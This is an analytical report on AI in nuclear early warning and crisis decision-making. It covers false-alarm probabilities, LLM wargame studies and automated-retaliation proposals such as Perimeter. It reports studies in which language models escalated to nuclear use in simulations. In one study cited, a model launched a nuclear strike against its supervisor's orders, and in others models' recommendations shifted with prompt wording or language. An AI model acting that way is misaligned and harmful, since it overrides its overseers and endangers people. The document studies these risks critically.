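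Analysts also disagree about how dangerous the alarms were. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses a Senate Armed Services Committee report to reject the claim that false warnings nearly led the United States to war. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the fault. They could both be right, since an alarm that did little harm at the time might have done much more in a crisis.

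### How much an alarm is worth

Sagan's point about timing can be put in numbers, using the formula for flagged combatants. Suppose that a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of coming on a given day. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm means an attack is then

0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent. Yet this is a good sensor, with only one false alarm every 27 years. NORAD did far worse in practice, with four false alerts in the seven months from November 1979. In the month before those began, a radar in Oregon had mistaken an object in space for a missile from a submarine, as another set of documents from the National Security Archive shows.

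The 99.9 per cent certainty at Thule may have measured how closely the echoes resembled missiles. If so, it did not account for how rare attacks are, and the chance of an attack was far lower.

A second, independent sensor helps even more here than the second check on flagged combatants did. With the same error rates, both sensors would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and both would detect about 98 per cent of attacks. The chance that a double alarm means an attack is

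0.00000098 / (0.00000098 + 0.00000001) ≈ 0.99,

or about 99 per cent. If the second sensor stays silent, the chance of an attack is only about one in 10,000. Officers in 1979 and 1980 therefore had good reason to stand down when the other sensors showed nothing.

But the sensors can easily lose their independence. The table shows what happens if some faults affect both sensors, assuming the sensors still detect real attacks independently.

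| How often a false alarm from one sensor comes with a false alarm from the other | Chance that a double alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 50% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9% |
| Every time | 1% |

A single AI model that combines the two sensors could cause such shared faults. If the model misreads an unusual event and reports that both sensors have detected an attack, officers would believe they had two independent alarms when they had only one. Even if this happened with only one false alarm in a hundred, a double alarm would have at most an even chance of being real.

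Lin thinks an AI combining all the early warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic exercise would supply all the data expected from an attack. But that depends on where the AI got its data. The satellites showed no launch, so a model connected directly to them might have exposed the fault. If it had received only the contaminated data shown on the screens, it would probably have made the mistake Lin describes.

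The result also depends on the assumed one-in-a-million chance of an attack. If intelligence reports were alarming enough to raise that day's figure to one in 1,000, a single alarm would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. But if those reports came from an image model that had miscounted missile launchers, a single false alarm would look like a very likely attack, even with the warning sensors working as designed. This is the best reason to share Shanahan's concern about AI in neighbouring systems.

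### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by working well. Nuclear-armed countries rely on some of their weapons surviving a surprise attack, so that no enemy can gain by striking first. Analysts call this strategic stability. Much of it depends on missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers, which are hard to find. Shanahan and Lin both fear that AI combined with better sensors could locate them. Although the software would only report their positions, that could tempt one side to attack.

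Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one. The chance of locating all 40 is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent, and on average four would stay hidden. If better software raised the 90 per cent to 99, the chance of locating them all would be 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. (This assumes that the searches succeed or fail independently. The enemy would also have to destroy the launchers before they moved.)

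The country that owns the launchers does not know how well its enemy's software can track them, and may assume the worst. It could build more missiles or adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an attack and before the attack lands. Launch on warning leaves very little time to discover that an alarm is false. Better tracking by one side could therefore make a faulty chip in the other side's warning system much more dangerous.

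The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop where 30 officials and experts discussed this problem. Some suggested that China was expanding its arsenal because it feared that its forces would not survive an attack, and that American image recognition could threaten its mobile launchers. But China could use AI to predict which areas American sensors would cover and move its launchers elsewhere.

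Neither Shanahan nor Lin claims that any country can already track these forces reliably. A country searching for submarines also has a base-rate problem, because an ocean contains far more whales and wrecks than missile submarines. Decoys make the problem worse. But a country that fears such tracking could change its plans before the technology works.

### Sorting the uses by risk

Lin thinks much recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons is too general. He notes that people who write reports about nuclear forces almost certainly use word processors that suggest the next word, which nobody minds, but that letting AI decide on a launch would be absurd. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes, and Lin offers six tests for judging them. The table shows the tests applied to two possible uses.

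| Test | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Are the stakes low? | Usually | No |
| Do businesses do something similar? | Yes | Not really |
| Do people have time to review the answer? | Yes | A few minutes at most |
| Can they check it against the truth? | Yes, by examining the part | Often only when the missiles land or fail to |
| Can the rest of the system work without the AI? | Yes | Only if the designers keep the separate sensor displays |
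| Can people limit the harm from a failure? | Yes, by replacing the part | Only if leaders wait before responding |

Planners who use AI to select targets in peacetime can spend weeks checking its suggestions, but they would have almost no time to check them during an attack. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control, for example by helping to identify people who should not have access to nuclear weapons.

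He says a use makes more sense the more of the tests it passes, though he admits the tests have no common scale. Counting passes could be misleading, because a warning system that passed four of the six tests would still be a bad idea if it failed the two on stakes and time for review.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop sorted the uses similarly but, surprisingly, put early warning among the low-stakes ones, because older, rule-based software already combines warning data from several command centres. They considered planning, targeting and decision support riskier, and worried more about any use that involved generative AI. Given the arithmetic of double alarms, combining warning data is probably low-risk only as long as officers can still see what each sensor reported.

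### Could better warning give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in early warning say it could prevent some of the false alarms that critics cite. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. That last kind of program might have helped in June 1980, when screens showed counts of missiles that the sensors had not detected.

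If such software made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that a single alarm meant an attack would rise from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. An independent second sensor would raise it much more. The software would also have to avoid filtering out real missiles.

Agahi also warns that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that decision requires political and military context that the software may lack. In 1995, the Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket but did not know that Norway had announced it.

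The argument about time, like Messmer's, is that faster pattern recognition would give leaders longer to think. Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If AI cut the time needed to check a warning from three minutes to one, the president would have two more minutes to decide. But some participants in the workshop feared that faster analysis would lead to faster decisions, leaving leaders with less time than before.

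American commanders have been ambiguous about whether AI should give the president more time to decide or lead to a quicker decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping the authority. Accelerating decision-making could mean either. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects AI to leave less time for human judgement and, like Talbert, fears that software will keep some good options from reaching commanders.

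Governments could also gain time without AI. Lin points out that a country without missiles in silos would not have to launch on warning to save them, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give up its own. Giving them up would allow a president far more than two extra minutes, but the country would lose part of its nuclear force. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance for comparing AI with alternatives like this.

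## Could machine advice make a crisis escalate?

A false alarm can make a crisis escalate, but governments can also move step by step towards a larger war while every sensor works properly. Advice from software could influence each step. Since 2024, researchers have studied this mainly by putting large language models in simulated crises and recording their choices.

### Three kinds of escalation

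Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly intensifies a crisis, for instance by threatening a nuclear strike to make an enemy withdraw. Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act crosses a line that the government did not know the other side had drawn. A country might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft, unaware that its enemy also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles. Accidental escalation results from an error or malfunction.

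Software could contribute to any of these by recommending the threat, leaving the radar's second purpose out of a target summary, or producing a false report. An enemy may also be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate act. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, China would have seen the boarding as deliberate.

Better testing could prevent some accidents, but it would help much less when a system makes the recommendation its designers intended and the enemy interprets the resulting action as the start of an invasion.

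### How advice could make a crisis worse

Faster decisions leave less time to send signals and to reconsider. Suppose a government halts its troops at a border to show that it wants to talk. If its enemy can plan and approve an attack within an hour, the attack may begin before anyone has worked out what the halt meant. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) defend the use of such models in national security but acknowledge that acting very quickly can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders may need to let tempers cool.

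Software may also misread the other side's intentions. Troops might halt to show goodwill, to wait for fuel, or to prepare an assault. The software may recommend pressing on if it mistakes restraint for weakness, or ignoring a serious threat if it mistakes the threat for a bluff.

Errors in machine assessment could grow if each side's software reacts to the other's moves. Suppose each side tries to calm a crisis by replying with 90 per cent of the force it thinks the other has just used. If their software is accurate, the force will fall to about 35 per cent of its original level after ten replies (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). But if both sides' software overstates the other's actions by 20 per cent, each reply will be 1.08 times as strong as the last (0.9 × 1.2). After ten replies the force will have more than doubled (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16), although both governments were trying to reduce it. A leader could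 break the cycle by waiting a day, but only if the ten replies took longer than that.

### The experiments of 2024

In an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, one language model at a time played all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. Each country had its own history and aims. Every day the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model worked out the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

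All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Sudden jumps in escalation followed no pattern the researchers could predict. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The worst model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained on human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer adjusts it towards the ones they prefer. An armed force would be unlikely to choose a model without this training.

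In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the people. The study's own wording is milder. Touchent (2026) quotes it in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* as saying that the models' answers "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". In that sentence, "significantly" refers to the effect of changing the scenario.

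Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including some built to reason at length before answering, and found that better reasoning did not remove the risk. In some simulations, a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the most widely reported of these studies in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and the other had far more army divisions (140 to 16).

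On every turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

The models chose from 30 described actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a hidden number, from −95 to 1,000. The side with the higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

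Payne also added accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, even if only a signal, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne still describes GPT-5.2 as "willing" to go that far. The criticism of that wording is fair, though Payne reports the accidents several times elsewhere. The post also points out that both games ended at once, so they don't show how either side would have responded to an unintended attack.

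None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. They de-escalated only by using less force. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but Payne's figure also includes responses to nuclear signals and threats. For what he calls tactical use, the rate was 18 per cent.

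The games give some support to the worry about misreading. GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline and lost all four of those games against other models, but it won six of eight with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. When the models underestimated an opponent, they were off by 135 to 179 points on average, roughly the difference between moving tactical nuclear weapons forward and threatening an enemy's forces with them.

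The result also depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about keeping allies' confidence, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished within 16 turns. An army that tested its system against a copy of that system could therefore misjudge how a crisis with a different one would go.

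### What the 95 per cent counts

The figure most often quoted from this study is 95 per cent, but sources disagree about what it measures. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, says that nuclear weapons were used on the battlefield (tactical nuclear use) in 95 per cent of games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a response to the alarming headlines, says that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games.

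Payne's paper uses the figure for two different results, each of which occurred in 20 of 21 games. One is that both sides made nuclear signals (at least one side did so in every game). The other is "tactical nuclear use", which he defines as level 450 or above on the hidden scale.

A game counts if either side reaches that level at least once, so the figure is much higher than the rate for each player or each decision. Payne's figures for each model show that players reached level 450 in 32 of their 42 appearances, or 76 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent of games, which may actually be this rate for players. Payne also lists 28 decisions at that level before a game's final turn. Even if both sides had also reached it on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 decisions, or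 11 per cent.

Some of those choices may not have been attacks, because two of the actions above level 450 are threatening to strike cities and preparing to do so. Payne says on three occasions a side threatened a strategic strike when the nuclear threshold had not been crossed. If his program counted actions by level number alone, a few of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear attack.

These corrections make the finding less dramatic, but the models were still far readier to use nuclear weapons than governments have been since 1945.

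### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models' advice on single decisions instead of running long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed country is in a crisis and the model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences to some scenarios. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order.

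All the models recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of their answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear weapons made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in a particular crisis. If five officers ask it separately, the chance that at least one gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one.

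A model that gives consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about crises and recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of cases, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

The country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than the added sentences did. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since countries have different nuclear policies and some threaten early use to deter a conventional attack. A quarter of a small sample of answers about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But planners who asked such a model to predict North Korea's next move could not easily tell whether its answer reflected real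 knowledge or a stereotype.

An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter summarise, found almost the reverse. The models it tested were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. The two projects used different models and scenarios, and the earlier one measured escalation in general, so both results could be right. A military staff should not assume that either pattern applies to the model it uses.

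Restraint in a crisis also did not carry over to other questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven did.

### A different answer in Japanese

Rian Touchent of the Sorbonne found that changing the language of a prompt could change the decision. In his game, two fictional countries compete for a resource called oranium. Only one has nuclear weapons, so it can destroy the other without risking retaliation. Nine rounds have already taken place, and the model chooses the nuclear-armed country's last move. Touchent tested nine models in four languages. He ran each combination 30 times for three versions of the game, in which the nuclear-armed country was losing, level or already winning.

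The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack.

| Position of the nuclear-armed country | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% |

In the winning version, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

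Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. In the winning version, an English prompt led to a launch 93 per cent of the time when Claude had to reason in English, and 37 per cent when it had to reason in Japanese. Touchent thinks the difference may come from Japanese texts about nuclear weapons, which pay attention to the victims. The Japanese answers often mentioned civilians or morality, although the prompt did not. His explanation is plausible but unproven. Claude also translated the prompts, so subtle differences in wording could have contributed, although Gemini, which did not translate them, showed a similar effect.

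In the original experiment, Claude launched 40 per cent of the time in the winning version in English. An even simpler change, adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, raised that to 93 per cent. Few officers would expect such a harmless-looking instruction to affect whether a model recommends a nuclear attack.

### Can users make the advice calmer?

If small changes in wording can make a model more aggressive, other changes should make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this in 2025 with a version of Rivera's game. They used Mistral 7B, a small, freely available model with little safety training, and started from the neutral situation. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

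One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The other added fewer than 50 words to the prompt of about 1,800 words. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | not stated | 8% |
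| Instruction to balance aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent and eliminated nuclear ones. Nuclear actions were already rare, at 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because armed forces will use them anyway and can learn to do so responsibly.

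The results undermine the idea that language models are bound to escalate, but they are weaker evidence that an armed force could rely on these fixes. The experiment covered one model and one starting point, and even the best version became more escalatory towards the end, averaging 6.5 on the last day. A lower temperature makes a model's answers more predictable, but if its most likely answer is to attack, it will recommend attacking more consistently.

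Advice that reduces escalation is also not always better. The study did not measure whether the countries achieved anything else, and in Payne's open-ended games GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to attack. A government that always told its software to look for ways to de-escalate might get advice to give in to a bluff. Nobody has a way to score good judgement in a crisis, so researchers measure things they can count, such as escalation.

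### How much can a game show?

The strongest reason to doubt the alarming results is that the games rewarded escalation. In Payne's games, a more severe action usually won territory, and avoiding a war had no value of its own. He finds it puzzling and alarming that no model made a concession, and suggests that training or a concern for reputation may explain it. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a model that made a concession would normally lose territory. The rules also reduced the value of threatening cities until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one.

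Touchent designed his game so that launching would always be the best move. In the prompt, he told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and he did not mention deaths. A model that launches under those conditions may just be playing the game well. When he asked about a nuclear strike without presenting it as a game, several models refused to answer.

The prompts also encouraged escalation. One of Payne's deadline scenarios told both players that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another said that when a country faces destruction, "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines used different scenarios with milder instructions. Payne admits he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

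All three 2026 studies included GPT-5.2, so the influence of the setting is easy to see. The rates measure different things, but such a wide range is hard to attribute to the model alone.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues' single crisis decisions | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's games without a deadline | 17% of its appearances (level 450 or above) |
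| Payne's games with a deadline | 100% of its appearances (level 450 or above) |
| Touchent's board game in English | 100% of runs |

Human players escalate in wargames too, and they also know that nobody will die. Payne had no people play the same games, so we cannot tell from the 95 per cent figure whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Jensen's and Touchent's studies have no human comparison either. Lamparth's study has one, but it offered no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out.

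No government is known to let a language model choose its moves in a crisis, and Payne says nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. A more realistic case is Elbaum and Panter's example of a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer and several superiors could then reject its suggestions. None of these experiments measured how often people would reject such suggestions. The West Point cadets followed bad advice about one time in twelve, but they were identifying aircraft, and a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike would presumably get more attention.

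A better test would give teams of experienced officers the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare their decisions. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran related crisis games with human players, varying how much a rival power used AI. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, this made no observable difference to the players' strategy. But the players were not taking advice from an AI of their own.

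### What survives the criticisms

The rates of nuclear use are not reliable predictions, because they depend too heavily on the rules and the prompts, and developers have since released successors to many of the models.

The inconsistency of the models' answers is harder to dismiss. Jensen's scenarios did not reward winning and always included an option not to escalate, yet the models often changed their answers when the researchers asked again. A commander who receives one recommendation would not know that another run might have produced a different one.

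The objection that prompts steer the outcome is also a reason for concern. In a real headquarters, an officer has to write the prompt, perhaps late at night, on deadline, for a superior who wants options for winning. American and Japanese officers planning together could describe the same crisis to the same model in their own languages and receive different advice. Elbaum and Panter are right that careful wording can help, but the officer has to know which words matter, and Touchent's example suggests they are hard to guess.

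Payne's results also show that a safety test under one set of conditions can be misleading. Anyone who saw only GPT-5.2's games without deadlines would have thought it too cautious, even after reading its written reasoning. It often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. Payne suggests that its training had set a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline could overcome. He cannot confirm this without access to the training details, but the model's behaviour clearly changed under deadlines.

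The three mechanisms are not equally well supported. Payne's games contain clear examples of models misreading restraint and resolve, and they show that the same crisis can go very differently depending on which two models play. They provide almost no evidence about speed, because a turn ends only when both sides have answered, however long that takes. The worry that faster advice would leave leaders too little time to signal and reconsider still rests on reasoning and on past crises.

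## Would a state deliberately automate nuclear retaliation?

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union considered a system in which a computer alone would order a retaliatory strike if an American attack had killed the leaders in the Kremlin, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*. It settled on a version that left the final decision to a few junior officers deep underground. The system's official name was Perimeter, but most people call it Dead Hand.

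### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the system's first steps. Once someone had activated it, Perimeter monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, launch authority passed to the bunker.

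Three officers there would then launch small command rockets, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). The rockets would fly across the country and launch all the remaining missiles. On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The test looked routine, but Blair (1993), an American specialist in nuclear command, later identified it as an exercise of this system. A book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* dates Perimeter to within two years of the false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983, though other writers put it later in the decade.

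Machines therefore assessed whether an attack had taken place and passed on the order, but people decided whether to give it. However, with no word from the leadership and sensors indicating explosions, an officer in a sealed bunker could hardly have checked whether the machine was right.

Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically if the top commanders died. He may have meant the last stage, in which the missiles responded to the command rockets. The names add to the confusion, because Vitalii Katayev, a former Soviet defence-industry adviser, said in a 1995 interview summarised by Rijmenants (2010) that Dead Hand was only one of two ways to trigger those rockets.

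Valery Yarynich, who spent his career on Soviet nuclear command systems, and another Russian source said that the Soviets built Perimeter to deter themselves, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who was sure he could retaliate had less reason to launch at the first alarm. This is the best argument for a dead hand, because it offers an alternative to launch on warning. Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders even if it was secret, but it could deter the Americans only if they knew about it. Yarynich thought it was utterly stupid to keep it secret, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

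Perimeter may still be running. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it and keep it on alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) repeated Wired's claim that it was still operating. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said more recently that it works and has been improved. None of these accounts establishes how often Russia switches it on, whether officers still make the final decision, or what the software now does. Russia benefits if its enemies believe the system works, which is a reason to treat Yesin's claim with some caution.

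### The case for an American version

Yesin's remark appears in Lowther and McGiffin (2019), *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, which called for the United States to consider its own automated system. Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, were worried that warning times were shrinking. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes, which could be too little for a president to confirm the attack, choose a response and send the order.

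Lowther and McGiffin considered three remedies. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place its own missiles so close to its rivals that they would want arms control. Each had serious drawbacks, so they added a fourth. The president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces.

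They described the details five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would show the president the closest match during a real attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response without the president's further approval. A president in a crisis could switch to automatic and tell the enemy so.

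The manual mode addresses a real weakness, since presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin. But a president could prepare for the decision in peacetime without AI.

In one respect the automatic mode would be more dangerous than Perimeter, because it would act when sensors detected incoming weapons. Perimeter waited for explosions and then for silence from the leadership. The false alarm of November 1979 could not have met both conditions, since nothing had exploded and the leaders were alive, but it might have triggered the American system. Lowther and McGiffin would require several algorithms of different design to agree, and a person would step in if they did not. Faulty data could still mislead all the algorithms at once, so Lowther and McGiffin's other safeguard, checking satellites against radar as the United States already does, would help more.

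Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, harshly criticized the proposal, mainly because removing people might lead to an accidental launch, the Bulletin reported. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, wanted a debate about technical strengths and weaknesses. They objected both to people who simply called such ideas crazy and to vague calls for an automated response system. Even a speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* who argued for using AI in almost all of NC3 made an exception for the automated release of nuclear weapons.

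Lowther and McGiffin had conceded some of this in 2019. They wrote that AI had failed many times, and that software could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way it could master the game of Go.

### What makes a threat believable

A dead hand is meant to be defensive, because it retaliates for a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a state could use automation to get away with aggression.

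Threats between nuclear powers are hard to believe, because carrying one out would probably bring ruinous retaliation. The outcome of a confrontation therefore depends partly on which side will run the higher risk, which a guest in an interview with 80,000 Hours calls "the balance of nerves". Strategists often compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Automating retaliation could work the same way, since a computer will follow its instructions even if the result is suicidal.

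Suppose that giving in would cost the threatened state 10 and that a nuclear war would cost it 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the other side carries out its threat, standing firm has an expected cost of 1,000*p*. The threatened state should give in when

1,000*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.01.

A chance of just over 1 per cent is enough to make giving in the better choice. If the state thinks a human leader would almost certainly back out, it might put the chance at 0.5 per cent. Standing firm would then have an expected loss of 5, which is less than the loss from giving in. If it learns that a machine will respond automatically, it might raise its estimate to 3 per cent. The expected loss from standing firm then rises to 30, and the state does better to give in.

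The machine might also fire by mistake, which would hurt both sides. If the chance of this during a crisis is 0.5 per cent, each side's expected loss is 5. That loss would cancel half the gain for a state that hopes to gain 10 from its threat, and a 1 per cent chance would cancel all of it.

The threatened state's choice depends on whether giving in would get the machine switched off. If it would, the risk of an accident is another reason to give in, and the threshold for *p* falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the machine stays on regardless, the risk is the same either way and should not affect the decision.

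### Asking British MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on the British public and members of parliament. They circulated the results as a draft, *Out of the Loop*, in 2025 and published them in January 2026.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

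The Russian system in the scenario is quite unlike Perimeter.

| | Perimeter, as reported | Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Russia's system in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership | Incoming weapons | Conventional NATO missiles or strike aircraft |
| Human step after the trigger | Officers in a bunker decide | None, unless the algorithms disagree | None |
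| Main purpose | Retaliation after decapitation | Faster retaliation | Keeping NATO out of Estonia |

The researchers asked people how likely Russia would be to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and whether they supported crossing it. Members of the public each read one version of the threat. There were only 117 MPs, so each read both versions, in random order. The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

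| Group | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the red line | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | Up 12.3 points | Lower | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

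These percentage-point figures measure different things. The 12.3 points are a rise in the average estimate of the danger, while the 9 points are a fall in the share of MPs who supported crossing the line, or about ten of the 117. Schwartz and Horowitz write in their August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, that members of the public were over 13 points "more likely to believe" that Russia would launch, which could be misread as a rise in the number of people who believed this. The figure may come from the second survey, because in the paper's first survey the increase of more than 13 points was in the perceived risk of an accident.

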